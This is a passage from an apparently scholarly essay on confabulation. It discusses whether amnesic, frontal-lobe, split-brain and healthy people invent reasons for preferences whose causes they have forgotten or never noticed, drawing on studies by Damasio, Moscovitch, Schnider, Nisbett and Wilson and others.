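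Researchers have to know that a patient has a preference before they can conclude anything from the patient's failure to explain it. In Todorov and Olson's study, only one patient in three had a learned preference to explain, and most of the amnesic patients in the gambling studies had none.

### How the question shapes the answer

David's answers depended heavily on how researchers phrased their questions. In a second task, Damasio showed him the three faces together and asked what he knew about them. David could not name them and did not remember ever meeting them. When Damasio then asked which of the three was his friend, he consistently chose the one who had been kind to him.

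It would be unfair to say that David invented a past when he chose a friend, because the question used the word "friend" and required him to pick someone. Taken literally, his choice implies a history with that person, which he had been unable to report a moment earlier. But in the wording that Turnbull and colleagues quote from the original paper, the researchers asked him to pick the person he would like best, which doesn't imply any history. He could have followed a faint feeling to choose a face, but to explain the choice he would have needed something to say about the person, and he had already shown that he had nothing to say about these people.

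A rating requires even less, since a patient in Johnson and colleagues' study could give the bad man a low mark without claiming to know anything about his life. If she had explained the mark by saying "he doesn't seem very nice", she would have been reporting a real impression, and the low ratings would have been evidence of it. To say "he stole from his employer", she would have had to remember part of his biography or invent the claim. A researcher who recorded only that she "gave a reason" would have missed this difference.

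Experiments with healthy players of the gambling task show how much the wording of the questions can change the result. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues interrupted the game to ask players what they knew and felt about it. For a while the players could say little more than that they liked or disliked certain decks, and they often guessed at how the decks worked. The researchers concluded that good choices can come before conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2004) used a detailed questionnaire and found that players could say roughly how good or bad the decks were after 20 cards, and that most could identify the good decks after 50. Bowman and colleagues (2005) just asked players to rate each deck after every 20 cards, and the first ratings were already informative.

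A person who can't answer a broad question may still answer a narrow one correctly. An amnesic patient might respond to "Why do you prefer him?" with "I don't know" but to "Does he seem honest to you?" with a firm yes. Because the narrow question supplies a reason, though, a yes doesn't show whether the man's apparent honesty influenced the patient's choice or the researcher introduced the idea.

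### Invented events and visible features

In the exchanges that Damasio describes, David never invented a past event to explain a preference. That would be the most striking of several ways a patient could explain a preference they can't trace. Someone who preferred the good man's photograph might say, for example, that he had once lent her money. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome are known for giving this kind of answer when a doctor asks what they did yesterday, and many readers probably think of it when they hear that amnesic patients make up reasons.

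A patient could also explain a preference by pointing to something he can see or hear, such as a man's kind eyes or a cheerful melody. He can do this without remembering where the preference came from. David could identify the cause of a pleasure he was feeling. According to Damasio, he knew that he was happy because he was eating a favourite food or looking at a pleasant scene. Damasio once caught him stroking the arm of the philosopher Patricia Churchland and telling her how soft she was. David was naming a quality he liked and could feel at that moment, so he had as good grounds for the remark as anyone. So if he could not explain why he preferred the kind stranger, it was not because he was generally unable to give reasons.

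Reasons of this sort are difficult to judge, because appearance does influence people. Suppose that an amnesic patient in an experiment like Todorov and Olson's gives these ratings out of ten:

| | Described as doing something good | Described as doing something bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy-looking face | 8 | 6 |
| Untrustworthy-looking face | 5 | 3 |

In this invented example, a trustworthy look adds 3 points and a good deed adds 2. The patient has forgotten the deeds and says she likes the first man because he has an honest face. She has named the larger influence on her rating but missed the smaller one. Suppose another patient's ratings depend only on the deeds, but he gives the same explanation. His answer looks much more like a confabulation. A researcher could distinguish the two patients by comparing their ratings across all four kinds of face, but not from what they said about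 one face.

The forgotten deed may also have changed how the face looks to the patient now, a complication that Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia illustrates. If the man's expression seems warm to her because she once read that he had rescued a child, she may be acting on that apparent warmth. Her explanation would then be correct about the warmth but leave out why his face looks warm to her. Johnson and colleagues' ratings fit this possibility, since the biographies affected the patients' general impressions of the men as well as their choices.

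Coronel's amnesic voters, who kept choosing the candidate closest to their own views, raise a similar problem. If one of them had said "I chose him because he thinks the way I do", she would have been right about the candidate and probably about how her preference began. But she would still have been confabulating if she said it only because people usually vote for candidates they agree with, and not because she still felt some agreement with him from reading his positions.

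### Bare liking, "I don't know" and two odd answers

The patient can also decline to give a reason and just repeat the preference, as in "I like him better." The experiments document this kind of response best, because the researchers collected choices and ratings. But a choice in a test is weak evidence of how a patient would answer "why", since someone who points to a photograph might still give a reason if asked.

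A patient who answers "I don't know" admits to lacking an explanation. Damasio writes that David "did not know why he chose one or rejected the other", and that he simply did so. Damasio is describing David's state of mind and does not present this as something David said, although writers often attribute the answer "I don't know" to David.

The nearest thing to a direct question came during the week of encounters, when David turned into a hallway and saw the unpleasant woman waiting a few feet away. He flinched, stopped for an instant, then let someone lead him gently to the examining room. Damasio immediately asked him whether anything was the matter and whether he could help. David said everything was all right.

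Damasio believes that the sight of her caused a brief emotion and a brief feeling, which David couldn't connect to anything. That would explain his reply, but he may instead have failed to notice that he had flinched, or noticed and thought it too trivial to mention. He may also have been being polite, as most people are when a doctor asks if they are all right. Damasio did not ask him why he had stopped, so David never had to explain himself or admit that he couldn't. The episode shows only that he did not volunteer an invented reason when he had the chance.

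*Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* leaves a similar uncertainty, because it tracked patients' moods and not their explanations. People who search for a cause can end up inventing one. But the woman who said she had to find out why she felt sad didn't say what she usually found, and she was describing a mood rather than a preference for a person.

Claparède's patient gave the most famous answer. Claparède reported that when he asked why she had pulled her hand away, she asked whether a person didn't have the right to withdraw her hand. When he insisted, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she never recognised this idea as a memory.

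Her first reply refused the demand for an explanation. Her second was a general statement that named exactly what had hurt her, not an invented event or a feature of the doctor. People seldom expect a pin in a handshake, so the idea almost certainly came from the pinprick, which makes this a case of source amnesia. Whether her answer was confabulated depends on what counts as adequate grounds, but either way she is a poor example of a patient who made something up. Her answer had the right kind of history, like the belief that Goldman's Sally got from reading the *New York Times*, but from her own point of view it was only a thought that had occurred to her.

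Another man's fears also matched their forgotten cause. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* summarises Krikorian and Layton's report on a man who had been buried under 5.5 metres of sand and had gone without oxygen for about 15 minutes. In the weeks after he recovered, he was almost constantly afraid of dying. He kept thinking that the earth would open and swallow him, and he had nightmares about being buried alive, although he had no memory of the accident. These thoughts may have come from what other people told him about it. But if they came from the accident itself, a patient with no memory of an event can still say something accurate about what caused an aversion, without knowing that it is accurate.

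### Which patients the claim fits

The claim is plausible for patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. Johnson and colleagues showed that these patients can form preferences and lose the information behind them, and some of them invent events freely when a doctor asks about their past. But they may not need to invent events to explain their preferences. A patient who can't remember yesterday but answers "What did you do yesterday?" anyway has to make up an event. A patient who is asked "Why do you like him better?" can look at the photograph and say that the man looks kind, which may be partly true. The choices and ratings in Johnson and colleagues' study are good evidence that such patients have preferences they can't trace, but they don't show how the patients explain them.

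There is even less evidence for the claim in patients whose amnesia comes from damage to the hippocampus alone. Forgetting the source of a preference doesn't force a person to invent one. Todorov and Olson's single successful patient and Coronel's four voters show that such patients can have preferences whose source they have forgotten, but the findings concern only what they chose. David, the patient cited most often on this subject, has damage well beyond the hippocampus, so his case can't support or undermine the claim about this group. His frontal damage might have led one to expect invented answers, but he gave none in the hallway.

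David and Claparède's patient also do not show that invention is rare. If half of all amnesic patients would make up a reason when asked to explain a preference, two patients chosen at random would both fail to do so one time in four. These two were not even chosen at random, since researchers wrote about them because they were remarkable. The conversations also took place under very different conditions, with Claparède pressing for an explanation and Damasio offering help.

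A study could settle much of this by adding one open question to Johnson and colleagues' design and recording every answer word for word. The researchers would have to make clear that "no particular reason" was an acceptable reply, and also ask patients to choose between two men they had never seen. If patients said "he has a kind face" just as often about these strangers as about the man with the good biography, the answer would reflect how they talk about photographs in general, not the forgotten biography. It would be much better evidence for the common claim if patients invented meetings or favours mainly when they had forgotten a real biography.

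Turnbull and colleagues warn that some carers may feel free to speak critically to people with Alzheimer's disease because they assume the patient will soon forget. The patient may forget the words but still dislike the carer. Suppose a woman with dementia refuses to let a particular carer wash her and, when her daughter asks why, says that the carer stole her purse. The purse is in the drawer, so the daughter knows the accusation is false, but her mother may still have cause to dislike the carer.

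## Why some patients invent an answer and others say they do not know

Amnesia alone does not make people confabulate. Some patients who can remember nothing of the past week say so, while others whose memory is no worse describe events that never happened. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, reports no correlation between how much memory patients have lost and how much they confabulate.

Researchers disagree about what else has to go wrong before a patient invents an answer. Most theories are about false memories of events, such as a patient's claim that he went to work yesterday, not reasons for liking someone. But each theory has implications for how a patient will answer when a doctor asks why she prefers one man to another.

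### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into two types. A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question that tests the speaker's memory. A spontaneous confabulation comes without prompting, and patients often act on it. Kopelman thought the provoked type was a normal response to a weak memory, and the spontaneous type occurred when a patient had frontal lobe damage as well as amnesia. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* explains that people always reconstruct part of what they remember, and that they make more mistakes when the memory is weaker. Healthy people who retell a story long after hearing it also add things that were never in it.

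An invented reason for a preference is normally provoked, because people seldom explain their likes and dislikes unless asked. The woman with dementia who accused her carer of theft would have confabulated spontaneously if nobody had asked her and she had begun to hide her purse. If Kopelman is right, any patient with a weak memory might invent a reason when questioned, even if their frontal lobes are healthy.

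In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation are more and less severe forms of one disorder. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and classed six as spontaneous confabulators because they had acted on their own false stories at least once. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words each patient produced when trying to recall a list. One woman of 58 produced none, but she packed her suitcase and told a nurse that she had to feed her little boy, although her son had grown up long ago. Another, aged 42, produced 37 wrong words but never confabulated in conversation. The two types can therefore occur separately.

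Patients who produced more wrong words also tended to recall more of the right ones after a delay (a correlation of 0.76). Schnider and his colleagues suggested that these patients were searching their damaged memories more widely and so recalling more words, both right and wrong. By analogy, the patients who try hardest to explain a preference might give the most true reasons as well as the most false ones, although recalling words from a list is very different from explaining why one likes someone.

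The same patients also took a test of the popular idea that people confabulate to hide embarrassing gaps in memory. It mixed ordinary questions with 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nine of the 15 patients who took it answered none of the fake questions. The amnesic patients who were not spontaneous confabulators answered 1.1 of them on average, against 0.8 for healthy people. The spontaneous confabulators averaged 3.2, but their scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. So most of these patients could leave a question unanswered. A question about a preference may be more tempting to answer, though, because a man's photograph gives the patient something to talk about.

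### Failures of search and checking

Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of retrieving a memory. In associative retrieval, a cue brings the answer to mind almost automatically, as the question "Where is Paris?" does for most people. A question like "When were you last in Paris?" usually requires strategic retrieval, which has several steps:

1. The person works out what kind of memory would answer the question.
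2. She uses what she knows about her life and the world to find a better cue, such as a holiday with her sister.
3. The cue brings something to mind.
4. She checks whether it answers the question and fits with what else she knows.
5. If it does not, she searches again or gives up.

In Moscovitch's theory, first set out in 1989, frontal damage can disrupt both the search of memory and the check on what comes to mind. If the search fails, the patient has nothing to say. Giving no answer is the most common error, even among patients who confabulate. If something wrong comes to mind and the check fails, the patient says it and believes it.

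Moscovitch's best-known patient is HW, the man Bortolotti calls Henry, who said he had been married for four months and had adopted his four children. HW had extensive damage to both frontal lobes after a haemorrhage, but scans showed his temporal lobes were spared. Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation, because HW gave it as an honest answer to a simple question. The adoption was a secondary confabulation, which reconciled the short marriage with his having four children. HW laughed and agreed that his story sounded a little strange, but still believed it. When he said he was a divorced Catholic and the interviewer pointed out the difficulty, he replied that his first marriage had been invalid.

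Secondary confabulations resemble invented reasons for preferences, because in both cases the speaker accepts something as a fact and looks for an explanation. HW's reasoning was sensible in itself, because a man who really had married four months ago and had children in their twenties and thirties might well have adopted them. But HW failed to treat the need for such an unlikely explanation as evidence that he had been married longer.

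Moscovitch also compared confabulating patients with other amnesic patients whose memory was at least as poor. He gave them twelve words, such as "letter" and "angry", and asked them to describe a particular event in their lives in response to each. The four confabulating patients averaged 9.0 confabulations, the other amnesic patients 1.2 and healthy people none. In a second test, about historical events, one confabulating patient responded to "assassination" by describing a shooting contest between David and Goliath, with a rifle against a slingshot. The groups were very small, but the difference is hard to explain by memory loss. Patients also have to bring something to mind before a faulty check can let it through. One of the four confabulating patients could not respond to any of the words, and she also confabulated least in daily life.

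The theory implies that a patient with only hippocampal damage, when asked to explain a preference, will search for the reason, find nothing suitable and say so. A patient with frontal damage may say the first thing that comes to mind, such as that the man is his cousin. When Moscovitch asked one patient about places in Toronto, the patient correctly located familiar landmarks and said that he didn't know the unfamiliar ones, but he confabulated about those he only half recognised. A face that an amnesic patient likes without knowing why may be like a half-recognised landmark, since it feels familiar enough to suggest that there is an answer.

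The frontal part of the theory is in some doubt. Schnider and colleagues found that standard tests of frontal function did not distinguish spontaneous confabulators from other amnesic patients. Moscovitch explains such results by proposing that these tests mainly detect damage to the outer sides of the frontal lobes, whereas confabulation follows damage to their lower middle part.

### Mistaking the source or the time of a memory

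The psychologist Marcia Johnson, who worked on the experiments with photographs of a good man and a bad man, attributes confabulation to faulty source monitoring, the process of judging whether a memory comes from something experienced, imagined or heard about. On her account, people rely on clues such as how detailed the memory is and whether it fits with what else they know. A woman who remembers the colour of a man's kitchen tiles will probably conclude that she has been in his house. If her judgement fails, she may mistake an imagined event for a real one.

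This theory would directly explain how someone could invent a past event to account for a preference. Suppose a patient likes a man and, while wondering why, pictures him carrying her shopping. A healthy person would know that she had just imagined this, but the patient takes it for a memory and says that he once helped her. However, researchers have found poor memory for sources both in spontaneous confabulators and in people who have neither amnesia nor a tendency to confabulate. Moscovitch regards poor source memory as a symptom of faulty retrieval, not as the cause of confabulation.

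Schnider's own theory is about time. He and his colleagues showed patients a long series of pictures and asked them to say when one had appeared before. An hour later they used the same pictures, but repeated different ones, and told the patients to ignore the first session. If a patient called a picture a repeat when it had appeared only once in the second session, the patient was probably remembering it from the first.

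To score the test, the researchers divided each patient's false alarms by their correct detections in each session and took the difference:

(false alarms₂ ÷ hits₂) − (false alarms₁ ÷ hits₁)

A patient with 4 false alarms and 32 hits in the first session and 16 false alarms and 32 hits in the second would score 16/32 − 4/32 = 0.375. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than all the amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously. But several of the confabulators had learned the pictures about as well as the other patients.

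In a later version with four sessions, the spontaneous confabulators made more false alarms each time, but they detected true repeats about as well as other amnesic patients. Schnider concluded that they could not suppress memories irrelevant to the present. On his account, any sight or question activates many memories, and the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, helps suppress those that do not belong to the current situation, a process called reality filtering. Recordings from healthy people suggest that this happens 220 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before they have fully recognised it. This early timing may explain why confabulating patients are so certain, because an old memory already seems to be about the present when they become aware of it.

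A patient whose reality filter has failed might explain a preference with a memory that is real but out of date. She might say she likes a doctor because he has just promoted her, when she is remembering a manager from thirty years ago, and then get ready to go to work. But the picture test did not predict how many wrong words patients produced in the list test. Schnider's theory therefore does little to explain why an amnesic patient who knows where she is and what year it is invents a modest reason when asked for one.

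### Recent evidence from Korsakoff's syndrome

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who confabulated throughout a hospital stay of about twelve weeks. C thought that it was 1976 and that he had come to the hospital as an aircraft technician. Like HW, he also gave a sensible explanation for something that was not true. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, although his brother visited him every week.

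C's brain scan showed marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes, which Kopelman thinks explains why C's confabulation was so severe and persistent. Kopelman compared him with two patients who did not confabulate. One had damage to both temporal lobes but not the frontal lobes, and the other had damage to the middle of both frontal lobes but not the temporal lobes. This fits the idea that confabulation requires both amnesia and frontal damage, but one patient of each kind is weak evidence.

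Confabulation often fades while the memory loss remains. Another of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old receptionist, confabulated profusely when she was admitted but had stopped about a month later. Her memory was still severely impaired three months after that, although her general intelligence had not declined. A schoolteacher who had confabulated when he first fell ill no longer did so spontaneously seven years later. But *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* found that 42 people with long-term Korsakoff's syndrome still confabulated more than healthy people, mostly about events in their own lives.

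A patient's explanation of a preference may therefore depend on how long she has been ill. In her first weeks in hospital, she might say that she likes a nurse because they were at school together, and a year later she might say that she doesn't know why. If so, amnesia alone would not explain her first answer, since on both occasions she would have forgotten where the preference came from.

### The split-brain interpreter

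A different explanation for invented reasons extends Nisbett and Wilson's view of healthy people to patients. On this view, a patient who invents a reason is judging what could plausibly have caused the preference, as anyone does, but without some of the evidence. If so, people can invent reasons without having amnesia or frontal damage.

The best-known evidence comes from split-brain patients, people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere processes what appears on the left side of a person's view and controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere does the same for the right side and right hand (Gazzaniga, 1998). Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so after the operation a picture shown briefly on the left can influence what the left hand does even though the patient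 cannot say what the picture was.

In an interview in Miller and Kingstone (2011), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recalls that he had studied such patients for 25 years before he and Joseph LeDoux began asking them, "Why did you do that?" In their most famous experiment, they showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and he chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. In Gazzaniga's account, published by the Planetary Society, the patient explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Patients also explain movements that follow a command to the right hemisphere. In Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a patient given the command "Walk" explains that he is going to get a Coke.

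Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly generates explanations for what a person does. In *Who's in Charge?*, as quoted by a reader on SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness* (2014), he says that "I don't know" would have been the correct answer about the shovel.

The patient's answer was a good inference from what he could report. He knew he had seen a claw, and he could see that he was pointing to a chicken and a shovel. A chicken shed connects all three. He could have checked this answer carefully and found nothing wrong with it, because the part of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow. The case suggests that a person can invent a reason even when they check their answers properly.

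Scientific American's later *Spheres of Influence* complicates the case by pointing out that the operation leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and that an emotional picture shown to one hemisphere can still affect the other's judgement. So a patient might get some feeling from a picture he cannot name. That feeling matters little when he is explaining why he chose a shovel, but it matters a good deal when he is explaining a preference, because it could be real evidence about why he likes something.

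Scholars also disagree about whose choice the patient was explaining. In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter tries to defend both the intuition that a split-brain patient has two minds and the opposing intuition that he is still a single person. If one mind chose the shovel and another explained the choice, the explanation was closer to a mistaken guess about someone else than to a confabulated reason for one's own preference. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) ask whether each hemisphere can introspect. If the right hemisphere can, the patient may still have had access to the true reason but been unable to put it into words. An amnesic patient such as David has no comparable memory of the events behind his preference.

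The experiment also can't show that the left hemisphere is especially inclined to explain things, because that hemisphere usually controls speech and would produce nearly all spoken explanations anyway.

### What each view predicts for hippocampal patients

The two views lead to different predictions about patients whose damage is limited to the hippocampus. If people invent reasons only when their checking fails, these patients should mostly say that they don't know why they like someone, because their frontal lobes are healthy. If inventing reasons is ordinary inference, they should explain their preferences as readily as anyone else, because they have lost their memories of events but still know a great deal about the world. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015), such patients can even say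 what medical breakthroughs are likely in the next ten years. If they can do that, they can surely work out why someone might like a man with a friendly face.

Research on false memories supports the first prediction. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and add 28 more whose hippocampi were normal. In Schnider and colleagues' study, a patient with damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes produced four wrong words, and a patient with probable hippocampal damage after a cardiac arrest produced one. Both counts were within the normal range, and neither patient confabulated spontaneously. The amnesic patients in Moscovitch's cue-word test also rarely confabulated.

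But these patients could have no false memories and still check their answers poorly. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that the hippocampus itself produces confabulations. In their model, it places information in a person's own past, present or future. If damage elsewhere distorts the information it receives, it may present a habit as a single event, so that a retired man says he went to the office yesterday. If disease has destroyed the hippocampus on both sides, the patient has no false memories to report, however poorly he checks his answers. Patients with partial damage can still confabulate, and Dalla Barba and La Corte mention several with inflammation of the area. Many amnesic patients have only partial damage, so they do not clearly test either view.

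A more serious problem is that nearly all this evidence concerns events. Healthy people readily admit that they can't remember what they had for lunch on a particular day last year, but they seldom say they have no idea why they like a friend. Someone who invents a lunch is claiming to remember it, and a working check can detect that the memory is missing. Someone who explains a preference by how a man looks isn't claiming to remember anything, so the same check could miss the invented reason, as it may have done with the chicken shed. I therefore expect hippocampal patients to say "I don't know" about yesterday but to give reasons for their preferences fairly often.

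Nobody in these studies asked patients to explain why they liked something, so that expectation is untested. Researchers could test it by asking patients with hippocampal damage, patients with frontal damage and healthy people to choose the photograph of the man they prefer, then suggesting false reasons for the choice. Some reasons would be plausible, such as that he has an honest face. Others would conflict with something the person could see or ought to know, such as that he has a beard when he is clean-shaven, or that he is the person's brother. If patients invent answers because their checking is faulty, those with frontal damage should accept many more of the absurd reasons than the other two groups. If all three groups accepted the plausible reasons equally often, ordinary inference would be enough to explain why they accepted them.

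## How healthy people explain preferences whose cause they missed

Researchers have seldom asked amnesic patients to explain a preference, but they have often asked healthy people. In a typical experiment, the researcher makes people like or dislike something, or knows of an influence on their choice, and then asks them why they prefer what they do. Most people answer readily, and most do not mention the cause.

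People may miss the cause of a preference because they forgot it or because they never recognized it. David was aware of each kindness when it happened but later forgot it. A shopper who takes the right-hand pair of stockings can see where they are on the table, but it never occurs to her that their position affects her choice. Either might confabulate a reason, but only David could once have given the true one, before he forgot the kindnesses.

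### Patterns that came with food

*Conditioned Preference in Humans*, by Johnsrude and colleagues (1999), reports the experiment most like those with amnesic patients. Twenty students did a task in which they saw abstract patterns and sometimes received food. One pattern came with food on 90 percent of its trials, and others did so less often. The students later said which patterns they preferred and why. They had come to prefer the pattern that usually came with food, but all twenty explained their preference by how it looked, with one saying that it "looks like a nerve cell".

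Johnsrude and colleagues assumed that such answers were confabulated. They had reason to be suspicious, since they had chosen which pattern would bring food and every student gave some other explanation. But a student who is asked why she prefers a pattern may think she is supposed to talk about the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson similarly write that a question about an object draws attention to its properties and away from the context in which a person encountered it. The food was part of that context. It may also have changed how the pattern looked to her, as a person's forgotten actions may change how their face looks to an amnesic patient.

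Researchers could show the same pattern to other students without any food. If those students also saw a nerve cell in it but did not prefer it, the resemblance could hardly explain why the first group preferred it.

It also matters whether the students had noticed that the food tended to come with one pattern. Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing, caused by repeatedly encountering it with something already pleasant or unpleasant. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it works on people who are unaware of the pairing.

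A similar argument began in the 1950s over experiments in which a person said whatever words came to mind and the experimenter murmured "good" after, for example, every plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns, and early investigators reported that the speakers did not know why. Later investigators questioned people more thoroughly and found that everyone who had changed what they said also knew what the experimenter was approving of. Some writers replied that the questions themselves had given people the idea. Nisbett and Wilson thought it unsurprising that people could name the cause, because the experimenter's "good" was practically the only thing that happened.

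The best-known modern experiment is by Olson and Fazio (2001). People watched a stream of images for certain targets. The stream also included cartoon characters paired with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Those who seemed unaware of the pairings still preferred the character that had appeared with pleasant things. Moran and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect when they excluded people who counted as aware under the original criterion, but none when they used three other criteria.

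These results make it doubtful that people often come to like things because of pairings they never noticed. But a strict criterion can also misclassify people. Someone who likes a character but has forgotten what appeared with it may guess that it appeared with something pleasant, and the researcher will then count her as aware.

Some of Johnsrude's students may therefore have noticed that the food and the pattern appeared together. But a student who noticed this and never thought of the food as a reason for liking a shape had no more evidence that the nerve cell explained her preference than a student who noticed nothing.

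### Disgust after a forgotten instruction

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) came closer to reproducing amnesia by making healthy people forget the cause. They hypnotised 64 people who were highly responsive to hypnosis and told them that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, which was "take" for half of them and "often" for the others. They also told them that they would not remember this instruction until they received a cue.

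The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing and marked on a line how disgusting and how morally wrong each act was. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. In one, a congressman "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby, and in the other he "is often bribed by" it. Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who did not remember the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acts 68 for disgust when the story contained their word and 43 when it did not. The ratings for wrongness were 74 and 65.

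The effect on wrongness was largest for the story about second cousins who had a sexual relationship (68 versus 43). There was almost no effect for the stories about a man who ate his dead dog and a student who stole library books.

In a second experiment, Wheatley and Haidt added a story in which nobody did anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions and chooses topics that will appeal to both professors and students. On average, readers rated his conduct 2.7 for wrongness and 2.3 for disgust when their version did not contain their word, and 14.0 and 20.9 when it did.

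Some participants found fault with Dan. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another said the story brought back bad memories of high school and made Dan seem a "popularity-seeking snob". Others gave up on finding a reason, and one wrote that they did not know why it was wrong, "it just is". So healthy people who no longer knew the cause of a feeling gave some of the answers that people expect from amnesic patients, such as inventing a fault or admitting that they did not know.

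Wheatley and Haidt do not say how many people made each kind of remark. The average rating of 14 was also low. Participants marked a line 14 centimetres long, and the hypnotic word moved the average mark from about 4 millimetres to 2 centimetres from the end labelled "not at all morally wrong". Most readers probably still thought that Dan had done little or nothing wrong, and the striking explanations may have come from a few.

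Later research has also weakened the claim that passing disgust makes moral judgements harsher. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. If disgust did not change people's judgements, they had no change to explain. But the participants' feelings about Dan changed much more than their moral verdicts did, and disgust at him is closer to a dislike than a moral verdict is.

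The second experiment also included a real test of preference, though it has attracted less interest. Participants rated how much they would like to do various activities, such as taking a neighbour's child to see a Harry Potter film. Activities described with their word averaged 4.7 out of 7, and those described with the other word averaged 5.4. Participants gave only ratings, so we don't know how they would have explained the lower ones.

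One participant remembered the instruction but still felt disgust at the word, and commented, "I would wonder why and then make up a reason to be disgusted." Someone who knows that a reason is made up is not confabulating, at least when describing it afterwards. The comment suggests that a feeling can prompt people to look for a reason even when they already know the true one.

The forgetting in this experiment also differed from David's, because the participants still had a memory of the instruction and a cue could bring it back. People who respond strongly to hypnosis may also be unusually willing to go along with what an experimenter seems to want. Wheatley and Haidt partly guarded against this in the first experiment by having two assistants, who did not know which word each person had received, offer cookies with the words "Would you like to take a cookie?" People whose word was "take"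 accepted about half as many cookies as the others.

Lodge and his colleagues studied voters who had noticed what they read about the candidates and then forgotten most of it. These voters are the best healthy comparison for people with source amnesia. But the experiment is weak evidence of invented reasons, because it found only faint signs that voters searched their memory for points that fit their preference.

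Nisbett and Wilson predict that explanations will become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the particular cause and fall back on general ideas about what causes such reactions. One of these voters might explain her choice on the first day by mentioning the candidate's position on taxes, and a month later by saying that he seems honest. Researchers could test this by asking the same voters both times and checking whether their reasons had moved closer to those a stranger would suggest.

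### Stockings, detergents and an irritating accent

In most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the cause was in plain view. In the stocking experiment, 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. The researchers had found a similar effect with 378 people and four different nightgowns. They discovered both effects by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. When an interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

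In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Later they were asked for examples of various things, such as a detergent, and gave the first that came to mind. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the proportion who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

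When the researchers raised the possibility, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had detected the influence. For each word, they divided the number of students who reported being influenced by an estimate of the number who had been. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. It would be 244 percent if, for example, the pairs had led 9 extra students to give the word but 22 said that they had been influenced. At least 13 of the 22 would be wrong, and the other 9 might be right only because the question had suggested the answer.

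The experiment closest to the amnesic cases concerned dislike of a person. Students watched one of two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the friendly version found these features attractive, while a majority who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them like him less, and denied that their dislike had affected how they saw the features. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had cause and effect the wrong way round.

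An amnesic patient who dislikes a man because of a forgotten insult, but says it is because the man has an unpleasant face, could be making the same mistake. The mistake may be only partial, though. Once a viewer's dislike of the teacher has made his accent grate on her, the accent may make her dislike him more. Comparing the two groups shows that the coldness came first, but doesn't rule out that the accent added to the dislike afterwards.

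People also reported influences that had no effect. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hallway liked it no less than those who watched it without the noise, but 55 percent of the students who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that both kinds of error arise because people rely on shared theories about what causes what. Someone who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the guests did not include anyone he strongly disliked. These theories can come from explicit rules, cultural assumptions or personal experience. If none of them applies, people can look for a cause that seems to resemble the effect in meaning. A noisy saw seems likely to spoil a film, for example, but few people would expect a nightgown's position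 to make it more appealing.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows that people can be right about why they like or dislike something. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow was memorable and a plausible cause of dislike. But in their view, he would reach this answer in the same way if it were false. As evidence, they report that people who had only read descriptions of several experiments made much the same judgements about the causes as the participants did.

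The detergent experiment also shows why a group result is weak evidence about any one person. If the cues raised the proportion of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the correct explanation. For the other half, the cue may only have made a familiar brand slightly easier to think of. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

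### Disputes about the stockings and about awareness

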